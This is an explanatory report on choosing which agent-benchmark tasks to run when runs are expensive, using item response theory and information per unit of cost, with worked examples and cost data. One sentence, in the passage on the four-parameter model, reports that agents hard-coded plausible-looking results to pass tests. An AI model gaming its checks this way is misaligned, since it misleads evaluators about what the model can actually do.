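# Choosing Which Tasks to Run When Agent Benchmarks Are Expensive: Adaptive Testing by Information per Unit of Cost

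## What agent benchmarks cost and how item response theory measures ability

An agent benchmark is a set of automatically checked tasks used to measure how capable an AI agent is. An agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it act over many steps instead of answering once. A task may be to fix a bug in a real code repository or to find a fact that takes several web searches. The main result is the full-benchmark score, the share of all tasks that the agent passes.

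Getting that score requires running every task, and agent tasks are slow and expensive to run. Evaluators who can't pay for all of them have to choose which to run. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities with tests, has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because examiners also want a precise estimate from few questions. Its main tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models that link a test-taker's ability to the chance of a correct answer. Adaptive testing uses these models to choose each question based on the answers so far. The analogy is weaker on cost, though, because an exam question costs almost nothing to ask.

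### One run, from empty machine to grade

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent had to fix a function in a public code library that returned file paths with backslashes instead of forward slashes. By step 20 the agent had written a script that reproduced the bug, and at step 23 it made the whole repair by changing one line. It kept testing for another 22 steps and finished at step 45 with a patch that solved the task.

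Those 45 steps run inside a harness, the software that launches runs, sets their limits and grades them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness for nine benchmarks. It creates an isolated environment for the task, copies in the files, starts the agent, enforces any time limit and logs every call to the model. It then collects the output, applies the benchmark's scoring procedure to get a single pass or fail, and shuts the machine down. For coding tasks, the scoring procedure is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

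Most of the cost of running an agent benchmark is for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Providers charge per million tokens, with separate rates for input and output. An agent calls the model at least once per step, and each call normally includes the transcript so far, so the total input grows quickly over a run. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance tasks, 200 runs used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens. At the prices the paper lists, those tokens would cost between $0.78 and $2.98 on open-weight models (those that anyone may download) and roughly $12, $35 or $57 on three Claude models. These estimates all use one model's token count, and another model would use more or fewer tokens on the same tasks.

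The isolated environment, or sandbox, also costs money. Kapoor and colleagues' harness can use the evaluator's own computer, a lightweight container, or a rented virtual machine, with a graphics processor if the task needs one. Renting hundreds of machines at once cut their evaluations from weeks to hours.

Agent benchmarks also take a long time to run. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed 15 models on 77 long tasks in a computer terminal. The median successful run took 57 minutes, and agents spent 48% to 76% of each run waiting for the model to respond. The evaluators capped every run at three hours to limit cost. This cap is a form of inference budget, a limit on the tokens, steps, time or money a run may use.

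### What evaluators have paid

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is the best public record of what agent benchmarks cost to run. Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs with nine models for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tabulates a somewhat later state of the leaderboard, with 242 evaluations that cost about $46,000 in fees to model providers. Each evaluation covers one agent on one whole benchmark. The table gives the seven benchmarks that Ndzomga itemises, which account for 204 of the 242 evaluations.

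| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost of one evaluation | Highest | Cost per task, cheapest to dearest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50-task subset) | Fixes reported bugs in code repositories | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $0.08–32.00 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces computational papers | 45 | $66 | $510 | $0.05–11.33 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web search | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.05–17.14 |
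| Online Mind2Web | Operates websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.02–5.37 |
| SciCode | Implements scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $625 | $0.00–9.62 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.01–3.61 |
| USACO | Solves competitive programming problems | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.00–0.90 |

The medians add up to $790, so putting one ordinary agent through all seven costs nearly $800.

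The range in the last column shows how much agents differ in average cost per task. On SWE-bench, the cheapest agent, which used DeepSeek R1, averaged $0.08 a task, while the most expensive, which used Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort, averaged $32 ($1,600 over 50 tasks), or 400 times as much. The table does not show how much cost varies between tasks for the same agent, which an evaluator would need to know before picking tasks by information per dollar.

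Token prices explain much of the difference in cost between agents. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Scaffolds matter as well. Kapoor and colleagues report that on Online Mind2Web, one scaffold with GPT-5 cost $171 and another with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, for accuracies two percentage points apart. Because the model changed along with the scaffold, we can't tell how much each contributed to the ninefold gap. The SWE-bench costs are also too high by an unknown amount, because one of the scaffolds reused cached input and HAL counted it at full price, although providers charge less for it.

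These costs depend on when they were measured. HAL used the token prices of 24 September 2025, and Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of one OpenAI model, o3, had already dropped by 80% since its release. In June 2026, Shi and colleagues collected newer figures from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that records what recent models cost to run in the same scaffold. Running all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $715, $760 or $935, depending on the model, or $1.43 to $1.87 a task. GAIA cost $122 with the cheapest of the three models and $1,305 with the most expensive. In the more recent *Frontier3DBench* (2026), coding agents build 3D objects and scenes at average costs of about $0.27 to $21.17 a task, counting only the final successful attempt at generating each result. The $21.17 agent scored 62.29 out of 100, lower than the 66.02 scored by an agent that cost $1.01 a task.

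Prices have changed, but the gap between cheap and expensive agents is as wide as ever. High cost also affects the quality of results. Kapoor and colleagues ran each task only once in most of their evaluations because they couldn't afford repeats, and a team tuning an agent may want dozens of evaluations in one development cycle. At the June 2026 prices, $200 pays for at most about 140 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, so a team with that budget has to choose which ones to run.

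### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory assigns each agent a single number, its ability θ, and describes each task (an "item") by one or more numbers. The chance that an agent passes a task depends on how θ compares with the task's numbers.

In the one-parameter model, or Rasch model, a task has only a difficulty b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) fits this model to coding agents and treats an agent's ability as the sum of a number for the language model and a number for the scaffold.

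The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If an item's discrimination a is high, agents with ability just below its difficulty b mostly fail it and agents just above b mostly pass. If a is near zero, strong and weak agents pass at about the same rate, which often means the item is flawed. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many low-discrimination questions in ordinary language-model benchmarks had wrong answer keys.

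The four-parameter model puts a floor c and a ceiling d on the curve:

p = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With d = 1 this is the three-parameter model, and with c = 0 as well it is the two-parameter model. The floor, c, accounts for passes that don't require the ability, such as lucky guesses in a multiple-choice exam. In agent benchmarks, these might include the behaviour that Kapoor and colleagues found in their logs, where agents hard-coded plausible-looking results to pass the tests. The ceiling, d, accounts for failures that no amount of ability prevents, such as when a provider's rate limit cuts off the model, the scaffold doesn't report the error and the harness records a wrong answer. When c is above 0 or d is below 1, b is the ability at which the chance of passing is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, rather than the ability at which it is 50%. Each additional parameter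 also requires more data to estimate.

Calibration fits the task parameters to existing benchmark results from a set of reference agents. It also sets the scale of ability, θ, usually so that the reference agents average about 0 and most fall within two units of that. A θ of 0 therefore means average ability among the reference agents, not a lack of skill. To score a new agent, the evaluator holds the task parameters fixed and finds the θ that makes the agent's pattern of passes and fails most probable.

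This rests on two assumptions that can fail for agents. The first is that one number captures what the tasks measure. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they modeled several abilities at once, but they used question benchmarks, not agent benchmarks. The second is that results are independent of each other once θ is known, which fails if, for example, an outage at a provider ruins twenty runs in one afternoon.

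### How much one result reveals

Fisher information measures how much a single result is expected to sharpen the ability estimate. For any of these curves it is the square of the slope of p at θ, divided by p(1 − p). The slope says how fast the chance of a pass changes with ability, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, the noise against which that change has to show. In the two-parameter model the slope equals a·p(1 − p), so the expression shrinks to

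I = a²p(1 − p)

The information a task gives about an agent's ability θ peaks at a²/4 when θ equals the task's difficulty b, where a is the task's discrimination. A task that the agent will almost surely pass or almost surely fail gives very little information, because its result is predictable.

Take an agent with θ = 0 and three tasks with a = 1:

| Difficulty b | Chance of success | Information |
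|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Information from independent results adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√(total information). The three tasks together provide 0.55, for a standard error of 1.35. Most agents lie between −2 and 2, so an estimate with that much error is almost uninformative. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 requires total information of 11.1, which takes 45 tasks like the middle one or 106 like the hard one.

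Information depends on the square of discrimination, so when an agent has an even chance of passing, a task with a = 2 gives as much information as four tasks with a = 1. When the odds are uneven, higher discrimination can reduce information. Raising the hard task's discrimination to 2 lowers its information from 0.10 to 0.07, because the agent's chance of passing drops to 2% and the outcome is nearly certain. A highly discriminating task is therefore most useful for measuring agents whose ability is close to its difficulty.

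The formula for the standard error treats the task parameters as known and the model as correct. Neither assumption holds in practice, so the real uncertainty is larger than the reported standard error.

### The adaptive loop

An adaptive test estimates a model's ability, θ, runs the most informative remaining task, updates the estimate, and repeats until the estimate is precise enough. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, a version for benchmarks of single-turn questions. ATLAS starts each model at θ = 0 and first asks the question whose difficulty is closest to 0. It then picks each question at random from the five unused ones that are most informative at the current estimate, to avoid relying too heavily on one kind of question. After each answer, it recomputes θ and the standard error. It asks at least 30 questions and at most 500, stopping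 between those limits once the standard error falls below a set threshold.

In an example of the loop on the three tasks above, the evaluator starts by assuming that θ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A prior like this is needed because, after a single pass, the ability that best fits the data alone is infinite. The middle task has the most information, so the evaluator runs it first, and the agent passes. The most probable θ is now 0.40. At that ability, the easy task has an information of 0.16 and the hard one 0.14, so the evaluator runs the easy task next, though the values are close enough that a difference in price could reasonably decide the choice instead. If the agent passes the easy task, as it should four times out of five, the estimate rises to 0.54. If it fails, the estimate drops to −0.16.

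A round of adaptive testing takes seconds with questions but may take an hour with agent tasks. At that rate, thirty rounds in sequence would take more than a day, so evaluators who want to adapt have reason to select tasks in batches and run each batch in parallel.

### Back to a full-benchmark score

An adaptive test tends to choose tasks that the agent has about a 50% chance of passing. Given enough suitable tasks, a strong agent and a weak one will therefore both pass about half of what they attempt, even though the strong agent's tasks are harder. Their raw pass rates can't be used to compare them, so the evaluator needs a way to convert the ability estimate θ back into the score that people quote.

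Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, supply the usual one. Keep the real result for every task that the agent attempted, and fill in the predicted chance of success for every task that it didn't:

predicted score = (passes on tasks run + sum of p over tasks not run) / number of tasks

In the example, after the agent passes the middle task, its estimated θ is 0.40, and its chances of passing the easy and hard tasks are 0.80 and 0.17. Its predicted score is (1 + 0.80 + 0.17)/3, or about 66%, whereas the raw share of attempted tasks passed would be 100%.

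An evaluator who runs 50 tasks out of 500 is predicting nine tenths of the score with this formula. If the difficulties estimated from the reference agents don't suit the new agent, the prediction will be wrong with no visible sign of the error. Polo and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the estimate with a weighted average of the observed results alone, giving that average more weight as the number of observed results grows. This works when the tasks are a random or otherwise representative sample, but tasks chosen for their information usually aren't representative.

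### Three goals and the numbers that go with them

An evaluator who skips tasks may want to predict the full-benchmark score, rank agents, or estimate ability. Succeeding at one of these goals doesn't guarantee succeeding at another.

Checking score predictions requires agents that were run on the whole benchmark but not used in calibration, so that predicted and actual scores can be compared. A ranking only has to get the order right, but it should be tested on agents with similar scores, since almost any handful of tasks will separate a 70% agent from a 20% one. Ability is the hardest to check because nobody can observe θ directly. The indirect evidence is whether the item response model fits the response data, whether a short test gives the same θ as the whole benchmark, and whether θ predicts anything outside the benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues tested the last of these by measuring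 how well a model's standing on one question benchmark predicted its standing on another that targets the same skill.

Ranking agents by ability can give a different order from ranking them by score, even when every agent has run every task. In the one-parameter model, two agents that pass the same number of tasks on the full benchmark get the same θ. In the two-parameter model, passes on discriminating tasks count for more. Li and colleagues used the three-parameter model in ATLAS to rank more than 3,000 language models on single-turn questions. Ranking by θ instead of accuracy moved 23% to 31% of the models by more than ten places.

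Mean absolute error is the average gap between predicted and actual scores, so 0.05 means five percentage points. It doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low, or how far apart the agents' scores are. An error of 0.02 is small enough to distinguish agents whose scores differ by 0.20, but too large at the top of a leaderboard where they differ by 0.01.

R² compares the squared prediction errors with the spread of the actual scores. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score, and negative for anything worse. R² can be misleading because the same errors produce a lower value when the agents' scores are closer together. If four agents score 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 and every prediction is 0.15 too high, R² is 0.55. If the agents instead score 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, the same errors give an R² of −6.2.

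In both cases the order is perfect, so a rank correlation would be 1. Spearman's ρ correlates the two lists of ranks. Kendall's τ counts pairs, and without ties a τ of 0.80 means that 90% of all pairs are in the right order, as Ndzomga explains. Neither measure changes when every agent's score shifts by the same amount. Both are also insensitive to errors about which agent is first. If two rankings of twenty agents differ only in the order of the top two, ρ is still 0.998, even though a leaderboard's reader may only want to know which agent is best.

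All these measures also use the full-benchmark score as the true value, but with one run per task that score depends partly on chance. On 50 tasks, this randomness can give it a standard error of up to 0.07.

### How these methods reached language models

According to Ge and colleagues, Lalor and colleagues were the first to bring item response theory to natural language processing, in 2016, describing models by ability instead of accuracy. Later work mostly diagnosed benchmarks, for example by finding questions that no longer distinguished between models. Zhuang and colleagues tried adaptive testing on language models in 2023, but only to rank them. In 2024 Polo and colleagues used the theory to save money in *tinyBenchmarks*. They predicted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 14,000 questions, from 100 of them, with an average error under two percentage points. In 2025 Hofmann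 and colleagues added adaptive selection in Fluid Benchmarking. They calibrated on 102 language models and tested on checkpoints saved during the training of six others. With a fiftieth of the questions, they got less noise and better predictions on MMLU than random sampling did. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks in *Are We Testing Too Much?*. The 2024 and 2025 results come from pools of thousands of single-turn questions. Agent benchmarks have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and most of the direct evidence on them dates from 2026.

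### Four ways to spend the budget

Evaluators disagree about how to spend money on testing agents. One proposal is to use the results so far to choose each next task by its information per unit of cost. Ndzomga would instead give every agent the same reduced set of tasks and report only the ranking. Others, including Shi and colleagues, want to learn more from each run or replace some runs with cheaper questions. Still others think the choice of tasks isn't the main source of error and that evaluators should worry more about the scaffold, the settings and chance variation in a single run.

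## The case for choosing each task by information per unit of cost

Methods for shortening tests usually count questions, which works when all questions cost about the same. Agent tasks differ widely in cost, and an evaluator's budget is a sum of money or a deadline. Cutting a benchmark from 500 tasks to 50 saves much less than 90% of the money or time if the remaining 50 are the long ones. Supporters of cost weighting would therefore divide each task's Fisher information by the expected cost of running it, and start with the tasks that have the highest ratio. Psychometricians developed this rule for human exams, where they divide by the candidate's expected time instead.

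### Timing the questions in human exams

An adaptive exam that always asks the most informative question can take a long time, because it gives strong candidates hard questions and hard questions tend to be slow. To allow for this, the exam needs a prediction of how long each question will take. The usual tool is a lognormal model that the psychometrician Wim van der Linden proposed in 2006. Kern (2017), in *Using Response Times in CAT* (computerised adaptive testing), explains it by analogy with speed in physics, with the labour that a question demands in place of distance:

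ln T = β − τ + ε

Here T is the time taken, β is the question's time intensity and τ is the candidate's speed. The noise ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/α², so a high α means that the question takes equally fast candidates about the same time. The expected time is then

E(T) = e^(β − τ + 1/(2α²))

If times are measured in seconds, a question with β = 4 and α = 2 takes a candidate of average speed (τ = 0) about 62 seconds and a faster candidate (τ = 0.5) about 38. The last term in the exponent accounts for the few very slow answers that pull the mean above the median.

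Fan, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Utilizing Response Time Distributions for Item Selection in CAT*, proposed asking the question with the largest

I(θ) / E(T)

The candidate's speed doesn't affect which task to run next, because it multiplies every expected time by the same factor, e^(−τ), and so leaves the order of the ratios unchanged. Likewise, if an agent's model costs ten times as much per token, every task becomes ten times as expensive and the best next task stays the same.

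Kern tested the rule in a simulation built on about 500 questions from a real high-stakes exam. On a 30-question test, choosing questions by information divided by expected time, rather than by information alone, cut the average duration by 34% and raised the typical error in the ability estimate from 0.39 to 0.42. This comparison understates the rule's benefit because the time saved could have been used to ask more questions. In Kern's other results, fifteen questions chosen by the ratio took slightly less time than ten chosen by information alone, and the typical error was 0.57 instead of 0.64.

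A later simplification, MIT-S, divides information by the average logarithm of the times that past candidates took, so it needs no individual time model. In a simulation of 5,000 candidates on a real bank of 595 pre-algebra questions, it saved 12% of the testing time under the three-parameter model, with about the same precision as choosing by information alone. The logarithm is probably much of the reason the saving was modest. Average times in the bank varied 23-fold, from 23 to 539 seconds, but the logarithms of those two numbers differ only twofold, so slow questions were penalized only lightly.

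Under the one-parameter model, where all questions discriminate equally well, time had more influence on the choice. A 20-question test took 54% less time, but 78% of the questions in the bank were never used. When the designers had the test pick at random from the five best questions at each step, the unused share dropped to 34% and the time saved was still close to 40%.

This overuse of quick questions is the main drawback that exam researchers found. Candidates can tell others about questions that come up often, and the exam board wastes the money it spent writing questions that never come up. To reduce the overuse, Fan and colleagues proposed a second rule that combines time with a-stratification, which sorts questions by discrimination and saves the most discriminating for late in the test, when the ability estimate is good enough to make use of them. Choe (2014), in *Controlling item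 exposure for response time-informed item selection in computerized adaptive testing*, found that stratification balanced the use of questions well but lost part of the time saved and increased the error.

Choe, Kern and Chang (2018), in *Optimizing the Use of Response Times for Item Selection*, offered a more flexible rule:

I(θ) / |E(T) − v|^w

Setting v = 0 and w = 1 gives Fan and colleagues' criterion, and w = 0 ignores time. Between those values, the exponent w controls how heavily time counts. For example, with v = 0, a one-minute question with information 0.2 scores higher than a three-minute question with information 0.5 when w = 1 (0.20 to 0.17), but lower when w = 0.5 (0.20 to 0.29).

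The centring value v steers the choice towards questions that take about v minutes, so candidates finish at more similar times. In simulations with artificial and real question banks, Choe and colleagues found that well-chosen values of v and w reduced the average and spread of testing times, as well as the overlap between candidates' tests, with little loss of accuracy. Kern reports that the centred version made tests slightly longer and errors slightly larger than the plain ratio did.

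Evaluators of agents could also use the exponent. If their cost estimates are rough, setting w to 0.5 limits the effect of errors. Centring makes less sense for them, because it passes over the cheapest tasks to treat candidates alike, and it doesn't matter if one agent finishes later than another.

The evidence from exams comes from simulations. Kern wrote in 2017 that no large-scale exam used response times as an active part of the test. The choice of method may also matter less than the number of proposals suggests. LSAC, which runs the US law school admission test, describes a comparison in its *Research Reports* where four ways of using response times gave nearly the same precision.

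### The budget as a knapsack

The ratio also follows from the evaluator's problem itself. An evaluator with budget B wants the set of tasks that gives the most total information without costing more than B. Write Iᵢ for the information in task i, cᵢ for its cost, and xᵢ for the decision to run it (1) or skip it (0). The problem is then to

maximise Σ Iᵢxᵢ while keeping Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B

Choosing the tasks that give the most information within a fixed budget is a knapsack problem, named for packing the most valuable load into a bag of limited capacity. The comparison works because the information from independent runs adds up, as do their costs.

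Suppose the evaluator could buy any fraction of a task. Moving a dollar from a task that yields 0.08 units of information per dollar to one that yields 0.21 would add 0.13 to the total. The best plan would therefore buy tasks in order of information per dollar, starting with the highest. Real tasks can't be split, so the money left over may not cover the next task on the list. The selection then loses at most the information that task would have given. When discrimination is 1, no task gives more than 0.25, so a selection with total information of 6.4 is within 4% of the best possible.

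The guarantee is weak when a single task takes up most of the budget. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks and the evaluator has $30. One task costs $1 and gives 0.1 units of information. The other costs $30 and, with a discrimination of 3 and even odds of success, gives 2.25 units. The cheap task has the better ratio (0.10 per dollar against 0.075), so the evaluator runs it first and can no longer afford the other. The evaluator gets less than a twentieth of the information that the $30 task would have given.

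To prevent the worst of this, the evaluator can compare the set chosen by ratio with the single most informative task that fits the budget, and take whichever gives more information. That choice gives at least half the maximum, because the set and the first task that didn't fit together give at least as much information as the best possible selection. With a few hundred tasks and costs rounded to the cent, a computer can also find the exact optimum in seconds. In an adaptive test, the evaluator repeats the selection after each batch, because the information in every remaining task changes with the ability estimate.

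Here is what $30 buys in four cases:

| Tasks bought | Chance of success | Discrimination | Information per task | Total information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at $3.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 50 at $0.60 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.40 |
| 50 at $0.60 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| 10 at $3.00 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.32 |

An evaluator who ignored price would choose the tasks in the first row over those in the second, because each gives about twice as much information. Their standard error would be 60% larger than with the second row's tasks. Matching the precision of the fifty cheap tasks would take 26 of the $3 tasks, which would cost $78.

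The other two rows show how the advantage disappears. If the agent passes the cheap tasks 95% of the time instead of 85%, fifty of them give slightly less information than ten expensive ones. Discrimination has an even larger effect. When it reaches 1.6 on the expensive tasks, they give as much information as the cheap ones in the second row, and at 2 they give much more. Cheap tasks are a good buy only while they are hard enough for the agent to fail some of them and sound enough for those failures to reflect its ability.

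The best choice also depends on how many tasks of each kind are available. If the benchmark held only 20 of the $0.60 tasks from the second row, the evaluator would run them all for $12 and spend the other $18 on six of the $3 tasks. Total information would be about 4.1 and the standard error 0.50.

### Cost weighting on 65 language models

The best evidence for cost weighting in AI evaluation comes from single-turn questions. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, built a dataset called WILD with the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions. The questions come from 27 benchmarks, split into 163 subtests ("tasks" in the paper), such as the astronomy questions in MMLU. The models come from 26 organisations and range from one with half a billion parameters to commercial models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5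 Sonnet.

Prices vary greatly even among such questions. With GPT-4o, an average question from a subtest about faulty tables costs 60 times as much as an MMLU question about world religions.

Krumdick and colleagues tried to predict a language model's accuracy on 112 subtests from its answers to a few questions, none of which came from those subtests. This is harder than recovering its score on one benchmark. They fitted their item response model to 55 of the language models and tested it on the other ten, repeating this for 20 random splits.

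One ability seemed too few for such a mixture of subjects. In a factor analysis of the answers, a single factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and two more stood out from chance. The team therefore gave each model a general ability g, which affects every question, and two further abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, which affect each question to a different degree:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(g + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b)))

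The weights k₁ and k₂, called loadings, measure how much the question depends on each of the two extra abilities. When fitting the model, the team added a term that favors explaining the answers with the general ability alone. This keeps the estimates stable when there are few answers.

With several abilities, a question no longer has a single amount of information. It may reveal a lot about one ability and nothing about another. Krumdick and colleagues dealt with this by borrowing a criterion from the theory of experimental design called V-optimality, which favours the question expected to do most to reduce the variance of the predictions they care about. The score of a candidate question is

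s = i·cᵀMc / (1 + i·kᵀc), where c = Ck and i = a²p(1 − p)

Here, k lists the question's loadings, and C is the covariance matrix of the current ability estimates, which shows how uncertain each estimate is and how their errors vary together. The matrix M summarizes how strongly the questions in the target subtests depend on each ability.

With one ability, if the variance of the estimate is V, a question with information i reduces it to V/(1 + iV), and the score is proportional to that reduction. For example, a question with i = 0.25 reduces a variance of 1 to 0.8. A larger i always gives a larger reduction, so questions rank in the same order as they do by Fisher information. With several abilities the rankings can differ, because a question may be very informative about an ability that hardly matters for the target subtests, and M then gives it a low score.

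To account for cost, the team divided each question's score by the average number of input and output tokens that the models used for fitting had needed for it. When they added up a test's total cost, they counted input tokens at half weight because providers charge less for them.

Without the cost term, 16 questions chosen by information brought the mean absolute error on the 112 subtests below seven percentage points, using 141,000 tokens. With the cost term, reaching that level took 22,000 tokens. Random selection needed almost 400,000. On this dataset, choosing by information therefore reduced token use by a factor of nearly three, and adding the cost term reduced it by a further factor of six.

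Krumdick and colleagues also tried choosing the cheapest questions, regardless of how informative they were. This did much worse than the combined rule because those questions gave too little information about ability. The combined rule used some cheap question sets much more than others. It chose many questions from MMLU's miscellaneous section, at about 120 tokens a question, and from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, but few from three other cheap sets, including ARC's grade-school science questions. It also dropped an algebra subtest and a costly reading test that had been chosen often when cost was ignored, so the cheaper test had a different mix of subjects.

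An evaluator with one benchmark may not need the elaborate model. When Krumdick and colleagues used 16 questions to predict accuracy on the subtest those questions came from, the error was 5.46 points with their model and V-optimal selection, and 5.39 points with the ordinary two-parameter model and Fisher information. The extra abilities in their model improved predictions of accuracy in one subject from questions in another.

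It is uncertain how far the saving extends beyond these questions. The main analysis excludes reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, because they cost more and have additional settings such as reasoning effort. The team ran a small check on one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, using eight subtests to predict eight others, and saw no significant loss of accuracy. But the selection rule in that check didn't include cost, so the check doesn't show whether average token counts from other models accurately predict how many tokens a reasoning model will use.

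WILD also consists mostly of short problems with clear answers, and Krumdick and colleagues warn that long tasks with planning and tool use may draw on abilities that WILD doesn't cover. In *CFAgentBench*, the construction-finance benchmark, an average run used about 26,000 tokens even with input counted at half weight, which is more than the whole 22,000-token test.

### Estimating the cost of an agent run

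The rule requires an estimate of each run's cost beforehand. An average over earlier test-takers seems good enough for exam questions and single-turn prompts, but agent runs are less predictable. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that complex tasks used more tokens on average, but that one run could use up to 30 times as many as another run on the same task.

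With variation like that, an average from a few past runs can be badly wrong. Suppose a task costs $1 nine times out of ten and $30 the tenth time, for an expected cost of $3.90. An evaluator with ten past runs has a 35% chance of never having seen the expensive outcome, and would then estimate the cost at $1. Ranking tasks by the ratio makes this error worse, because tasks with underestimated costs move toward the top of the list. Using the median or the average logarithm, as MIT-S does, wouldn't help, because both give too little weight to the rare expensive runs, which the evaluator also has to pay for. A cap on spending per run limits the loss but may turn some slow successes into failures.

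The outcome of a run affects its cost too. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), which reviews earlier studies of token use, reports that failed attempts cost more than successful ones, with the extra tokens going to repeated file views, retries and work done after the agent had already found a solution. Expected cost then depends on the chance of success p:

E(c) = p × (cost of a pass) + (1 − p) × (cost of a failure)

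Suppose a pass costs $1 and a failure costs $3. A task with an 85% chance of success and one with a 15% chance give the same information, 0.13, but their expected costs are $1.30 and $2.70, so the easier task gives about twice as much information per dollar. Information per dollar, p(1 − p)/(3 − 2p), is highest when the chance of success p is about 63%, rather than at even odds. An evaluator who used a fixed average price for each task would run too many tasks that the agent is likely to fail.

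Costs also depend on which agent is running. An agent that is uniformly more expensive causes no difficulty, because multiplying every task's cost by the same factor doesn't change how the tasks compare. Problems arise when different tasks are expensive for different agents. Suppose task X costs $1 and task Y costs $2 with one agent, but X costs $20 and Y costs $10 with another. The average costs are $10.50 for X and $6 for Y, which makes Y look cheaper even though it costs more with the first agent. Dividing each agent's costs by its own average before combining them stops the expensive agent from dominating. In this example, the two tasks then come out equal, which is right when the past results conflict.

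It isn't clear how much the task determines the cost. According to the review in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, token use varies with the model, the scaffold and the programming language, and only weakly with experts' ratings of the task's difficulty. The weak link to difficulty helps cost weighting, because it suggests that cheap tasks aren't all easy. But if most of the variation doesn't come from the task, expected costs won't differ much between tasks, and choosing by information per unit of cost will give nearly the same list as choosing by information alone. Krumdick and colleagues had subtests that differed in price by a factor of 60, but the tasks in a single agent benchmark may differ much less.

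Better forecasts of token use would help. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* had agents predict their own token use before starting a task, and the predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use. *TokenCast* (2026) proposes forecasting a run's total before it starts and revising the forecast during the run. Revised forecasts are useful to an evaluator who picks tasks in batches, because they show, before the current batch finishes, roughly how much money will be left for the next one.

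Dollars are a safer unit of cost than tokens if money is the constraint. In one case that *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites, removing 38.4% of the tokens that an agent's tools returned raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to look for the missing information. If the constraint is a deadline, the exam formula may not apply. Exam candidates answer one question after another, so the times add up, but an evaluator with enough machines can run fifty tasks at once and finish when the slowest one does. It then makes sense to leave out tasks that are likely to miss the deadline and choose among the rest by information.

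Several recent methods choose agent tasks by information without accounting for price. The adaptive procedure in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) runs the task with the highest expected Fisher information at each step. Ndzomga keeps tasks that between 30% and 70% of past agents solved, as a stand-in for high information. Under the one-parameter model, information in that band only ranges from 0.21 to 0.25, so even a modest difference in price between two such tasks should outweigh their difference in information. *DeltaSelect* (2026) comes closer to the knapsack approach. It ranks coding tasks by how informative they are and then fits a fixed set to an execution budget.

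*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) reports that choosing software tasks only for their information tends to produce a set of overly hard, similar tasks that predicts the full-benchmark score poorly. Dividing by cost might remove some of the hard tasks, because failures are expensive, but it doesn't address the similarity between tasks. The paper's remedy is to spread the selection across difficulty levels. An evaluator could do the same and choose tasks by information per unit of cost within each level.

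*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) tests cost-aware selection by replaying recorded runs of software engineering agents. Each recorded result has a price, and a selection policy spends a fixed budget buying results one at a time. The policies include random sampling, buying the cheapest results first, and favouring tasks with estimated success rates between 0.30 and 0.70. In the main version, the exact cost of each run is available before purchase, so a policy can skip any run that the remaining budget doesn't cover. In a real evaluation, the exact cost isn't known until the run has happened. The paper also includes a version without advance prices, which is the fairer test of whether weighting by cost would work in practice.

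## The case for one fixed subset that reports only rankings

Choosing tasks by information per unit of cost requires task parameters, a cost forecast and an ability estimate that changes after every batch. It also gives different agents different tests. Ndzomga thinks most users don't need this complexity. Someone choosing between two models or two scaffolds wants to know which agent is better, and can find out by giving both the same reduced set of tasks and counting the passes. A simple rule for picking those tasks should also keep working when new scaffolds and models arrive, because it is less likely to overfit than a method tuned to past results.

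### The mid-range rule and its five tests

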